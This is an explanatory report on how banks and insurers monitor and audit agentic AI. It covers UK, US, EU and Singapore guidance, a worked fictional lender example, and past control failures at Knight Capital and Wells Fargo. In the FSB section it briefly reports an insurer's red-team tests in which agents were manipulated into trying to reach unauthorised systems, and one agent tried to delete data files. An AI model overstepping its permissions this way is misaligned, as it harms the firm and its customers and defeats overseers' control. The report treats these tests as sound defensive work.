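# Monitoring and auditing agentic AI systems in banks and other regulated firms

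## What agentic AI does in a regulated firm, and who is meant to watch it

An agentic AI system is software in which one or more AI models pursue a goal over several steps and use tools that can change records, send messages or move money. Banks, insurers and other regulated firms have begun to use these systems in work that leads to decisions about customers or transactions, such as whether to pay a claim or grant a loan. A regulated firm is responsible for those decisions and cannot pass that responsibility to the software or the company that sold it. UK regulators made both points in October 2026. In a statement on agents that act for consumers, the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a body of four regulators, wrote that an agent's autonomy does not reduce the deploying organisation's responsibility, according to The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). The Competition and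 Markets Authority told businesses that using an outside supplier does not transfer responsibility for what an agent does.

The people who run or oversee a system monitor it continuously while it works. Auditors, who did not help run the system, check afterwards whether it and the controls around it worked as the firm claims.

### What makes a system agentic

Banks relied on models long before they used agents. A credit-scoring model takes a fixed set of facts about an applicant and returns a number, which is always the same for the same facts. A chatbot takes text and returns text. A bad answer from a chatbot can cost a customer money, but the bank makes no loan or payment until a person or another program acts on the output.

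An agentic system plans by starting from a goal such as "process this application", choosing a step, and using the result to choose the next. It calls tools, meaning it sends requests to other programs, such as a credit bureau's lookup service or the bank's own ledger. It keeps state, so a figure it picked up at step two is still there at step six, whether or not it is right. It also takes actions, some of which are hard to undo. All this makes it harder to monitor than a model that only produces a score. Two nearly identical applications can take different routes through the tools, and a tester who compares only inputs with outputs will miss most of what happened in between.

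The model is also only part of the system. In September 2026 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's conduct regulator, published material on the use of AI in cyber defence. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And Cyber Resilience* explains the material's term "harness", which means the tools, workflows, controls, data and operating environment around a model. Firms told the regulators that the value they got depended less on the model than on the harness. Their comments were about cyber defence, but the point also applies to lending. A bank that gives its existing language model a tool that can release money has changed the system, even though the model is the same.

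Mills (2026), in *AI and the future of retail financial services*, a review for the FCA's board, describes AI's growing autonomy by the role left to the human. An operator uses AI as a tool, and a collaborator plans and acts with it. At the consultant stage, the AI compares options and recommends one, and the human decides. An approver authorises actions the AI has prepared, and an observer watches outcomes while the AI acts continuously within agreed limits. The scheme comes from an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute (Burges Salmon, *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*). Mills expects accountability to become harder to trace as the human's role moves closer to observing, especially where models change over time and firms depend on outside providers.

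Some financial firms already use agentic AI commercially. The insurer Allianz automates claims for spoiled food with a system of seven specialised agents, according to a paper by the UK regulators' forum cited in Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI*. The US bank BNY is deploying hundreds of "digital employees", according to CIO Dive.

### One application, from documents to loan

The calculations from here on use a fictional US lender. It receives 10,000 loan applications a month and approves 4,000. It refuses anyone whose debt-to-income ratio (monthly debt payments divided by monthly income) would exceed 40% or whose estimated risk of default is above 4%. A person must approve any loan over $15,000. In all, 1,200 applications a month go to a person.

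Suppose that an applicant asks for $12,000 over three years. Her application passes through five components:

1. A document model reads her payslips and bank statements and extracts the figures: income of $5,000 a month, existing debt payments of $1,500.
2. An agent, built on a language model that a vendor hosts, gathers what is missing. It fetches her credit file, requests a page she forgot to upload, writes a summary of the case and proposes approval.
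3. A statistical model, which the lender built from its own past loans, estimates her risk of default at 3.1%.
4. A rules service applies the lending policy. The new loan would add about $400 a month, so her debt-to-income ratio is ($1,500 + $400) / $5,000 = 38%. Both figures are under their ceilings, and the loan is too small to need a person's approval.
5. A tool books the loan and sends her the agreement. Had the application failed at step 4, the same tool would have sent a refusal.

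At step 5, decision execution, the decision takes effect and the applicant owes $12,000. Before then, a mistake exists only in a file, and anyone can correct it.

Suppose the document model counted a one-off bonus as regular pay, and her real income is $4,600. Her ratio is then $1,900 / $4,600, or 41.3%, and the lender should have refused her. The rules service correctly compared 38% with the 40% limit. Testing the rules service alone, or the agent alone, would have found nothing wrong, so monitoring should cover the whole chain from document to booked loan.

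A person could have caught the bonus, but nobody looked. Of the lender's 10,000 monthly applications, 8,800 end without anyone reading the file. On Mills's scale, the lender's staff are approvers for 1,200 cases a month and observers for the rest, within a single system. Having someone approve every step is not a serious option either, because if the agent makes eight tool calls per application, it takes 80,000 actions a month. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in June 2026 that relying on a human in the loop for all agent actions was unlikely to be realistic, as quoted in Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026). HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業！* reports that Hong Kong's securities regulator also does not require human approval of every output, and wants controls in proportion to what an application may do and how much harm it could cause.

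### Four stages of control and three lines of people

A control is any rule, check, limit or review meant to prevent, detect or correct a wrong action. The lender can apply controls at four stages.

At the policy stage, the lender's credit committee writes down the 40% ceiling and the $15,000 limit. During model development, data scientists build the default model, and the lender can examine their data and test the result. It has no such control over the language model, which the vendor developed. At deployment, engineers connect the parts, write the agent's instructions and decide which tools the agent may call and with what permissions. At decision execution, the booking tool can reject any request that lacks either a pass from the rules service or a signature that the policy requires.

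Different people, often in different departments, work at each stage, and together they must turn the 40% ceiling in a policy document into a comparison in running code that uses the right income figure. A later section covers how this can fail. Development also continues after the lender goes live. In the February 2026 minutes of the Artificial Intelligence Consortium (2026), a forum that officials of the Bank of England and the FCA co-chair, members say that firms may have little control over vendors' updates, which often come at short notice. The lender could pass every test and be running on an altered language model a month later.

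Responsibility for the controls follows an older scheme known as the three lines. The first line is the team that runs the process, here lending operations, which owns the agent and answers for its results. The second line, the risk and compliance functions, sets the risk controls and challenges how operations applies them. It usually includes model risk management, through which banks inventory, validate, monitor and govern the models they rely on. Validation means independently testing whether a model or system is fit for its intended use. The third line, internal audit, tests the work of both operations and risk.

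Operations and risk teams are responsible for monitoring, and internal audit, the third line, is responsible for auditing. Suppose the share of the lender's applications going to a person drops one Tuesday from its usual 12% to 7%. The operations team can see this the same day and pause the agent before it books another loan. An internal auditor who arrives the following spring is too late to intervene, but can sample the year's loans, ask for proof that the ceiling applied to each, and find out whether anyone acted on the alert. The operations team's own account of that day is not enough, because the team has targets to meet and may prefer an innocent explanation.

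Agents put the most immediate strain on the risk function. The Bank of England held three roundtables with banks and insurers in late 2025, and its *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) records that second-line teams remain cautious enough about AI that they may delay its deployment. Participants attributed this partly to a shortage of skills. Several also thought that traditional validation would not remain viable as agentic systems spread, because it depends on understanding how a model's inputs map to its outputs. They wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and guardrails around the outcomes of whole systems.

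The FCA, as regulator, has come close to the view that firms need not explain their models, which one might otherwise discount because it suits firms. In October 2026 it published observations of good and poor practice, and it thinks agentic systems need continuous, conditional assurance, as The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports. Presumably that means a system may operate only as long as the evidence supports it. The FCA also saw some firms make the more basic mistake of deploying AI tools before settling who governed them, according to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*, and when risks emerged their staff had no clear way to raise the problem.

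### How far firms have gone

The best count of agents in finance is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), published on 26 October 2026. It is the fourth such survey the Bank has run with the FCA. Its percentages have several different bases, so each needs to be read with its own base. The numbers of firms in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

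| Finding | Share | Share of what | Number of firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses AI | 86% | all 196 respondents | about 169 |
| Has deployed AI agents | 80% | the 105 firms that answered the full survey | about 84 |
| Has agents that execute actions within predefined rules | 46% | the same 105 | about 48 |
| Has agents that need human approval for certain actions | 22% | the same 105 | about 23 |
| Has agents with broad autonomy | 2% | the same 105 | about 2 |
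| System comes from a third party | 39% | all AI systems reported | not a count of firms |
| System comes from a third party | 53% | reported systems that firms rated highly material | not a count of firms |

Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) gives the 80% figure without saying which firms it is a percentage of. Applying it to all 196 respondents would wrongly give 157 firms with agents, nearly twice the real number. All the figures describe only the firms that took part, not the whole sector. The Legal 500 notes that the respondents and the scope of the questions have changed since the 2024 survey, when 75% of respondents used AI. The rise to 86% is therefore a loose indication of growth at best.

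DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that productivity and coding agents are the most common kinds. One firm can run several kinds, so the categories overlap: 80% of firms have agents, and the same share use them for decision support. About 16% use agents to communicate automatically with customers, and 34% will if current plans hold. No more than 9% use agents to execute trades or plan to in the coming year, and the same limit applies to initiating payments and to approving customer outcomes.

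That puts the example lender well ahead of nearly every firm in the survey. Its system approves customers, mostly without human involvement. There is therefore little evidence about agents like this, and much of what regulators and firms say about them is based on expectation or on experience with simpler models.

Surveys elsewhere found similar uses, though not similar rates of adoption. Hong Kong's regulator questioned 20 large institutions and 78 of their licensed affiliates in July and August 2026. HK01 reports that 30% had agentic AI in their operations and another 25% were running pilots. The main uses were retrieving data, drafting, software development and operational workflows, with some use in trading. The gap between 30% and 80% may reflect what each survey counted as an agent more than any difference between London and Hong Kong. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global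 AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), four of the industry's five most common uses of AI are back-office functions.

The third-party figures are more worrying than the autonomy figures. Outside suppliers accounted for 33% of reported systems and 35% of highly material ones in 2024, and they now account for 39% and 53%. These percentages count systems rather than firms, so firms with many systems dominate them. According to Lewis Silkin's summary, the ten largest users have 62% of all highly material systems, so the 53% largely reflects those ten firms. They are presumably big firms, though, with many customers affected by each system. The same summary reports that 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for their own systems, while 24% did for third-party systems. For highly material third-party systems, 81% relied on the vendor's assurances and the contract, according to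 The Legal 500. The example lender is in this position with its agent, the component that decides what to look up and what to propose.

Firms have also been quicker to write AI policies than to monitor the AI they deploy. DIGIT reports that 94% of full-survey respondents had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring, and about as many reported periodic reviews. If both figures hold, roughly four in ten firms have an AI policy but reported no ongoing monitoring. The true share may be lower, because The Legal 500 describes the monitoring figure in connection with controls on data risk, and a firm could be monitoring its systems' decisions under another heading.

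## Which rules apply to agents, and what they ask a firm to show

The law that binds the example lender most directly is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which Congress passed in 1974, before AI agents existed. Under the Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must tell an applicant about a refusal within 30 days of receiving her complete application. It must give her the specific main reasons or tell her that she has a right to them. Reasons such as "You did not meet our internal standards" and "your score was too low" are not specific enough. The lender must then keep its records of the application for 25 months.

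The lender approves 4,000 of its 10,000 monthly applications, so it may owe reasons to as many as 6,000 people a month. It could give the reason "Your debt payments are too high for your income" if that led to the refusal, but "The agent did not recommend approval" would not be enough. To defend its reason later, the lender needs the payslip, the income figure the document model took from it, the comparison the rules service made, and proof of when it sent the refusal.

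These duties are binding law, so a regulator or court can penalise a lender for breaking them, whether a clerk, a formula or an agent made the decision. The requirements for what a firm must show about the agent itself are much less settled, because most of what financial regulators have written on agents is guidance. Guidance describes what supervisors regard as good practice, and a firm can depart from it without breaking the law.

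### US model risk guidance leaves agents out

In April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued new guidance on how US banks should manage the models they build or buy. The guidance, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2 and the OCC calls Bulletin 2026-13, excludes generative and agentic AI because the agencies consider both "novel and rapidly evolving" (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026). It replaced guidance from the Federal Reserve and the OCC that had applied since 2011.

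The agencies' definition of a model adds to the difficulty created by the exclusion. They define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. This leaves out simple arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules with no such theory behind them.

The lender's default model clearly meets the guidance's definition of a model. The guidance explicitly excludes the agent. It also excludes the rules service, which compares 38% with 40%, and the tool that books the loan, because both follow fixed rules. If the document model is generative, the guidance does not apply to it. If it is an older kind of machine learning, it is debatable whether reading $5,000 off a payslip counts as producing an estimate. The default model is therefore the only one of the five components that the guidance certainly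 covers, and the misread bonus that led to a wrongly approved loan arose in a different one.

The OCC also states that the guidance sets no enforceable standards, even for the banks it covers, and that a bank will face no supervisory criticism for failing to comply with it. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. If the lender's 4,000 monthly loans averaged $12,000, it would lend $576 million a year and, with three-year terms, have at most about $1.7 billion outstanding. Unless it has other large businesses, its assets are far below $30 billion, though the agencies say the guidance may suit a smaller bank whose models are numerous and complex.

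The agencies promised to follow up with a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents. They would use it to gather views, and it would not commit them to any action.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC addressed part of the gap on 4 November 2026 with Bulletin 2026-54, a framework for bank examiners. Its title refers to "Super Intelligence", the federal government's new name for artificial intelligence. The bulletin covers national banks, federal savings associations and the federal branches and agencies of foreign banks, according to Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026). From here on, the example lender is a national bank. A state-regulated lender would instead use the AI examination framework that the Conference of State Bank Supervisors issued in September.

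The OCC sorted sixteen examination topics into six pillars, which National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"* defines. Purpose covers what a system may do, and risk covers what happens if it gets something wrong. Control covers the safeguards against wrong actions, and oversight covers who watches the system and who answers for it. Resilience covers whether the bank can detect a failure, contain it and recover. Assurance covers evidence that all the controls keep working.

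For the lender, purpose would mean a list of the tools the agent may call, what it must never do, and when it must hand a case to a person. A law firm's summary in National Law Review advises banks to write such limits "in testable terms". "The agent cannot book a loan over $15,000 without a recorded approval" is testable, unlike "The agent supports lending decisions", because a tester can try to book a loan for $15,001 without approval and see whether it is blocked.

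The framework also has four illustrative risk tiers. Tier 4, the lowest, covers uses that a human controls and that expose no customer or financial data. Tier 1, the most critical, covers systems that have significant autonomy and could affect customers or money. The OCC did not supply a formula for scoring systems or attach a fixed set of controls to any tier. Examiners weigh the consequences of a mistake, whether the bank can reverse it, how much the system may do alone, how sensitive its data are, how easily someone can trace its outputs, and where the system came from.

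Technical sophistication does not decide the tier. The OCC's own example is that a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions might pose more risk than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents. The lender can illustrate this with invented error rates. Suppose its staff use a very capable model to draft summaries of the 1,200 applications that people review each month. If 10% of the summaries contain a mistake and reviewers catch 90% of those, 12 mistakes a month could influence a decision. Suppose too that a crude agent decides the other 8,800 applications by fixed rules and gets 1% of them wrong. Its error rate is a tenth of the drafting model's, but it mishandles 88 applications a month, and each becomes a loan or a refusal before anyone checks it.

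The lender's real system grants and refuses credit mostly without human involvement, which fits Tier 1. The lender might reasonably argue that the 1,200 reviewed applications belong in a lower tier, since a person approves each of them. That argument depends on the quality of the review. The OCC wants reviewers to have the expertise, information, time and authority to say no, and it recognises that high volumes of approvals can make the review ineffective.

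The OCC told banks that its framework creates no new supervisory expectations and that it does not expect them to assess themselves against it, as Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) explains. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) notes that the wording is permissive, describing what a bank "may" document or "could" consider. But an examiner can still use the framework at the next inspection to judge the bank under standards that do have force, so the permissive wording is a poor reason to ignore it.

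The OCC is firmer about suppliers. Like the UK's competition authority, it holds the firm that outsources accountable, and it extends this to "fourth parties", the suppliers of a bank's suppliers. If a vendor's agent runs on another company's language model, the bank is accountable for changes that company makes, even though it has no contract with that company.

### Twelve international practices

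Banks that operate in several countries also have international guidance to consider. On 15 October 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published twelve non-binding sound practices for adopting AI. In its June draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), the FSB called them a menu and said that following them does not release a firm from local law. The law firm Skadden still expects them to influence supervisors, according to Mondaq's *The FSB's Sound Practices For Responsible AI Adoption*.

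DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) sets out twelve practices. Four concern the whole organisation: strategy, accountability, risk management and the capacity to adapt. The other eight follow an AI system through its life, from the initial risk assessment and choice of technology to data, explainability, performance, human oversight, cyber security and suppliers. Most of this would apply equally to a credit-scoring model from 2005. The third and ninth practices place the greatest demands on a firm's monitoring. Under the third, the firm would record where and how it uses AI, and under the ninth, it would keep testing systems after launch.

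The FSB added material on agents between June and October. TechCentral's *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026) reported that the draft already suggested human approval for high-risk actions, such as transactions above a threshold. Under the final version, firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*.

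The lender already has one trigger for review, its $15,000 limit, but that depends only on the size of the loan. The applicant with the misread bonus asked for $12,000, so nobody looked at her file. A trigger based on risk might refer every application within three percentage points of the 40% ceiling to a person, which would have included hers, at 38%. This would mean more reviews, so the lender would need to count how many applications fall in that band before choosing its width.

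The FSB also dropped the June draft's suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees" and adapt human-resources controls to them. Under the final report, firms should instead recognise that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. This is an improvement, because an employee with permission to look up credit files will usually understand, without a written rule, that she should not delete them. In one of the report's case studies, testers at a large life insurer found that they could manipulate agents into trying to reach systems the agents had no authority to use. One agent tried to delete data files, DIGIT reports. These were tests, so they show that such behaviour is possible but not how often it happens in live systems.

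### The UK and the EU

UK regulators have mostly chosen to apply the rules they already have. The FCA proposed no new rules for AI when it published its findings on firms' practice in October 2026, and it expects firms to comply with the existing framework, according to National Law Review. That framework includes the Consumer Duty, which is binding and requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and to monitor whether customers get them. The duty would still apply to a UK lender if its agent arrived in a software update. The FCA's examples of good and poor practice are only illustrative. They apply to AI that a firm built, bought, received inside another product or gave to staff to support decisions, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026).

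In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, issued SS1/23, a supervisory statement on model risk. It sets out the PRA's expectations, mainly for banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital. Its five principles cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to limit the risk when a model performs poorly.

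The PRA defines a model more broadly than the US agencies do, in a document of similar legal weight. Its definition covers qualitative as well as quantitative output, so an agent's written recommendation to approve a loan could count as model output in the UK, although it falls outside SR 26-2 in the US. The PRA also asks banks to consider applying the same controls to important rule-based methods, even if they are not strictly models.

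The EU's 2024 AI Act is binding, and it is more specific about records than any of the guidance above. It treats systems as high-risk if they are meant to evaluate a person's creditworthiness, except to detect fraud, or to assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. The example lender can ignore the Act because it has only US customers, but a bank using the same system in Dublin could not.

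Under the Act, that bank would probably be both a provider, because it assembled the system and put it into service under its own name, and a deployer, because it uses the system. A provider must build the system so that it records events automatically over its lifetime. It must also collect and analyse data on how the system performs after launch (post-market monitoring), including, where relevant, how it interacts with other AI systems. A deployer must monitor the system in line with the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, and suspend it if it appears to present a serious enough risk. Both must retain the logs they control for at least six months.

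If a financial institution complies with the internal governance rules in EU financial law, the Act deems it to have met the deployer's monitoring duty. The institution can keep its logs with the documents that financial law already requires and build post-market monitoring into its existing systems, so it doesn't have to run two compliance programmes for one loan. But this makes the Act's monitoring duty only as strict as the banking rules that replace it, and legislators wrote those rules with people and conventional models in mind. If the rules turn out to require little about an agent's individual steps, an institution could be deemed compliant while doing little to monitor them.

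None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. For AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, the date is 2 August 2028.

### Singapore, US brokers and insurers

Other supervisors have begun to name agents explicitly, though mostly in guidance. In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk that cover agents and apply to all financial institutions. A firm would list its uses of AI and rate each by its impact, its complexity and how heavily the firm relies on it. Firms would have twelve months from the final version to adjust. Guidelines in Singapore do not carry penalties, but the authority can consider how well a firm follows them when it assesses the firm's risk. The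 reliance test is a useful addition to the American factors. The lender's agent proposes an outcome in all 10,000 applications and a person checks 1,200, so the lender relies on it heavily even if each loan is small.

FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, addressed AI agents in its 2026 annual oversight report, published in December 2025. Its concerns included agents acting without human approval, exceeding the authority the user intended, and taking so many steps that a firm struggles to trace the result. It suggested that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access to systems and track its actions. The report creates no new obligations, but FINRA's existing supervision rule binds its members, and a broker that cannot reconstruct what its agent did may have trouble showing that it supervised the activity.

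US states regulate insurance individually. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the state regulators' association, adopted a model bulletin on AI in December 2023, and many states have since issued it themselves. Under the bulletin, insurers should maintain a written programme for governing AI. It also lists examples of what a regulator may request in an investigation, such as validation records and vendor contracts. The bulletin is guidance too, but it rests on binding state laws against unfair trade practices. An insurer whose agent wrongly refuses claims would have to account for this under those laws, and its written programme would be part of the evidence.

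### Can model risk rules stretch to agents?

US banks spent fifteen years building teams, inventories and committees around the 2011 guidance. They have good reason to use these for agents too, because their validators are already independent of the business and they already know how to list models, rate them by importance and check their results. A bank that voluntarily applied the principles of SR 26-2 to its agent would break no rule, and would probably be better off than one that waited for agent-specific guidance.

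Critics reply that these rules were designed for systems that don't change. Steptoe notes that the OCC recognises that validation at a single point in time may be insufficient where a system's outputs vary or where updates, prompts or outside suppliers change its behaviour. Participants in the Bank of England's roundtables had a similar worry. A validator can run the lender's default model on 50,000 old loans and compare its predictions with the results, but she can't do quite the same with an agent that chooses which documents to request, because the old files contain only the documents that somebody asked for at the time.

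American Banker's opinion column *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complains that the agencies have left bankers to sort out agentic AI for themselves. That criticism was fair in April, and the OCC's November framework answers only some of it. The column also cites a less convincing statistic, from a report by Gallagher Re and MIT, that US lawsuits over generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. Hardly anyone used generative AI commercially in 2021, so almost any number of lawsuits in 2025 would have produced a very large percentage increase. We can also learn little about bank agents from lawsuits over generative AI in general.

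A more radical proposal is to change the unit of assurance, which is the thing that someone tests and approves. Under model risk management, that unit is the model. For agents, it could be the use, meaning a model together with its purpose, tools, permissions and human oversight. Suppose the lender uses one language model both to draft internal memos and to run its lending agent. A list of models would have one entry for both, while a list of uses would have two, one near the bottom of the OCC's scale and one at the top. If the lender then gave the memo tool permission to release payments, only the list of uses would show the change. The FSB likewise warns that agents' capabilities can change as they gain new tools or receive new prompts, in a passage quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026).

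Assurance by use has drawbacks. A large bank may have hundreds of uses and would test the same model repeatedly. It could also miss a fault in one model that affects thirty uses on the same day, which a list of models would reveal at once.

The industry's main lobby groups do not want regulators to stretch existing rules or write new ones. In its 21 July reply to the FSB's draft, the Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026), which represents large banks and other capital-markets firms, asked for practices that are principles-based, proportionate to risk and technology-neutral. The letter is addressed to Michelle Bowman, who chairs the responsible FSB committee and is the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision. Campbell (2026) reports in *Bowman* that two weeks earlier she had argued for lighter regulation of low-risk AI. The FSB's *Summary of document history* (2026) lists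 replies from many other bodies, including the American Bankers Association, the Association of German Banks and the AI Standards Lab.

The "synthetic employees" episode is fairly good evidence for this position, so dismissing it as self-interest would be too cynical. The FSB published the idea in June and withdrew it in October. If it had been a binding rule, banks might by then have spent months writing job descriptions for AI agents. But flexible principles rarely tell a firm how much evidence is enough, which is a serious weakness for monitoring. A firm could read every log, or none, and still claim to "monitor the system proportionately". The FSB seems to have recognized the limits of neutrality, since it responded to the consultation by strengthening the passages on agents.

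The case for assurance by use, with the list of models kept alongside it, looks strongest. Existing model rules can cover the accuracy of the lender's default model and perhaps of its document model, but they were never meant to settle the new question of whether a program should have authority to book a loan. The OCC has moved partway toward assurance by use by tying its tiers to consequences and autonomy, although it has left the standard of proof to each examiner's judgement.

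### What the lender should be able to produce

The table lists evidence the example lender could show for the main duties, again assuming it is a national bank. Only Regulation B is legally binding on the lender. The evidence listed for guidance is a reasonable reading of what an examiner or auditor might ask for, but no regulator has prescribed it. The last row would apply only if the lender offered the same loans in the EU.

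| Duty or expectation | Source and legal force | Evidence the lender could produce |
|---|---|---|
| Give a refused applicant specific and accurate reasons | Regulation B: binding | The notice and its date, the income figure used and its source document, and the rule or risk estimate that caused the refusal |
| Keep application records for 25 months | Regulation B: binding | A sample of two-year-old applications, retrieved complete |
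| Validate and monitor the default model | SR 26-2: guidance, not enforceable | An independent validation report, and predicted defaults compared with actual ones |
| Define what the agent may do | OCC framework: for examiners, no new requirements | A list of tools and permissions, with results of attempts to exceed them, such as booking a $15,001 loan without approval |
| Make human review substantive | OCC framework and FSB practices: guidance | For the 1,200 monthly referrals, what each reviewer saw, how long the review took, and how often reviewers disagreed with the agent |
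| Seek human approval when risk is high | FSB practices: voluntary | The written triggers, the reasons for choosing them, and a count of cases that met a trigger but reached no reviewer |
| Manage changes by outside suppliers | OCC framework and FSB practices: guidance | The vendor's notices of change, and the lender's own test results after each one |
| Contain and repair a failure | OCC framework: for examiners, no new requirements | The record of a rehearsal in which staff stopped the agent, processed applications without it and identified the affected customers |
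| Log events and monitor the system after launch | EU AI Act: binding from 2 December 2027 | Automatic logs kept for at least six months, a monitoring plan, and records of what the lender did with the findings |

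## Where control is lost between the written rule and the executed decision

The example lender could produce most of the evidence in the table above and still make loans that its own policy forbids, as it did when it misread the bonus. Such loans result from a control gap, which means that a requirement exists but no working control applies it to the action taken.

A firm can have an excellent written policy, but the policy cannot block a loan if nothing in the steps leading to an agent's action enforces it. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) calls this the "compliance-as-PDF" problem.

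### Following one rule through five forms

A firm can look for control gaps by tracing one requirement from the regulation to the firm's policy, to the specification and the model built from it, to the configuration running in production, and finally to the executed action. At each handoff, the firm asks who translated the requirement, who checked the translation, what evidence remains, and who owns the result.

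The regulation contains no percentage for the lender's debt-to-income limit. Under federal safety-and-soundness guidelines, a national bank should consider a borrower's overall financial condition and resources before it commits to lend, but the bank decides how. The lender's credit committee chose 40%. The table shows how the lender, if well run, might then answer the four questions.

| Handoff | Who translates | Who checks | Evidence that should remain | Who owns the result |
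|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation to policy | Credit committee | Compliance | Minutes with the reasons for 40% and the definitions of debt and income | Chief credit officer |
| Policy to specification and model | Analysts and data scientists | Model validators | A specification that cites the policy, and sample applications with answers worked out by hand | Head of lending products |
| Specification to deployed configuration | Engineers and the agent's vendor | A second engineer | The version and settings on every server, and the results of tests after release | Head of technology |
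| Deployed configuration to executed action | The agent and the booking tool | The booking tool's own check, then a daily comparison of loans with approvals | The rules service's pass, the agent's request and the loan as booked | Head of lending operations |

The lender has probably found a gap if it cannot fill a cell, or if two people each think the other's name belongs in the last column.

Agents make the biggest difference in the bottom row. In an older system, a booking program handled every approved application in the same way, so a tester who had seen it work a few times could expect it to keep working. An agent in effect translates the lender's rules into action 10,000 times a month, and it doesn't always do so in the same way.

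It helps to trace forward from the regulation to find requirements that no control enforces, and back from a booked loan to find actions that no rule covers, such as a tool call nobody anticipated when writing the policy.

Faults at different handoffs also accumulate. Suppose each handoff carries a requirement over correctly 95% of the time, and mistakes at different handoffs are independent. The chance that a requirement is carried over correctly at all four is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. If the lender had 50 requirements, about nine would be mishandled at least once, even though each team was right 95% of the time.

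Regulators have documented failures of this kind at the US broker Knight Capital, the US bank Wells Fargo and the UK online bank Starling. All three failures predate AI agents and involved ordinary software. They are good evidence of how rules get lost between people and systems, but not of how often this will happen with agents.

### Faults in the policy and the formula

Suppose the lender's committee defines debt as whatever appears on the applicant's credit file. Some buy-now-pay-later lenders do not report to credit bureaus, so an applicant could owe them $150 a month that the file does not show. If the applicant from earlier owed this and her income really were $5,000, her ratio would be ($1,500 + $400 + $150) / $5,000 = 41%. The lender would calculate 38% and approve her, and every later stage would work as designed. Staff would notice the fault only if they read a sample of bank statements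 and saw repayments to lenders missing from the credit file.

When Knight Capital turned a US regulation into internal controls, it made the mistake of starting from the controls it already had. The rule, adopted in 2010, required brokers to control the risks of their access to the stock market. According to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Knight's compliance staff met the business and technology teams, listed the existing controls, confirmed that these worked as intended and concluded that the firm complied. They did not consider what would happen if the software that sent orders to the market malfunctioned, which it later did.

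The lender's mistake over the bonus is a fault in the specification. Suppose the policy refers to "regular monthly income", but an analyst tells the document model to extract gross pay from the latest payslip. The two are the same for most applicants, but the applicant with the bonus has a regular income of $4,600 and gross pay of $5,000. A validator who tests whether the model reads payslips accurately will find that it does, because the mistake is in the analyst's instruction. One sign of the fault would be a jump in average extracted income in the months when employers pay bonuses, with no lasting rise in the salaries paid into applicants' bank accounts.

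Wells Fargo made a similar mistake, but it refused people it should have helped. Its software calculated whether struggling mortgage borrowers qualified for easier terms, and faulty formulas overstated the attorneys' fees in the calculation. According to *In the Matter of Wells Fargo Bank, N.A.* (2022), a consent order from the CFPB, the US consumer-finance regulator, the bank became aware of the problem in late 2013, reviewed it and concluded that it did not affect borrowers' chances of qualifying. The bank tried to correct the calculation anyway, but in March 2018 it found that the correction had failed and that it was still turning away some borrowers who qualified.

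Wells Fargo first disclosed that it had wrongly refused or failed to offer a modification to about 625 customers, with about 400 completed foreclosures, and said it had fixed the error in late 2015, according to CBS News' *Wells Fargo Says Mistake Led to Hundreds of Foreclosures*. In November 2018 the bank raised the figures to 870 customers and about 545 foreclosures and moved the end of the error to April 2018, as Fortune (2018) reported. The CFPB later put the compensation at about $77.2 million for some 3,200 accounts, or roughly $24,000 each, but its count covers a broader range of wrong outcomes and is not comparable with the bank's figures. The bank had twice treated a problem as harmless or fixed when it was neither. Recalculating a sample of old refusals with the correct fees would have been a better test than reviewing the formula.

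The same order covers a second, simpler Wells Fargo case. The bank promised to waive a monthly account fee for customers who made "10 or more debit card purchases and/or payments from this checking account" in a statement cycle. Its system counted only debit card transactions, and only those that posted within the cycle. Between 2012 and 2020 the bank wrongly charged more than 4 million account holders, and it is paying them over $141 million. That is about $35 each, or roughly three months' fees, which may be too little for most customers to complain about. Testing a few accounts with ten ordinary payments and no card purchases would have exposed the error.

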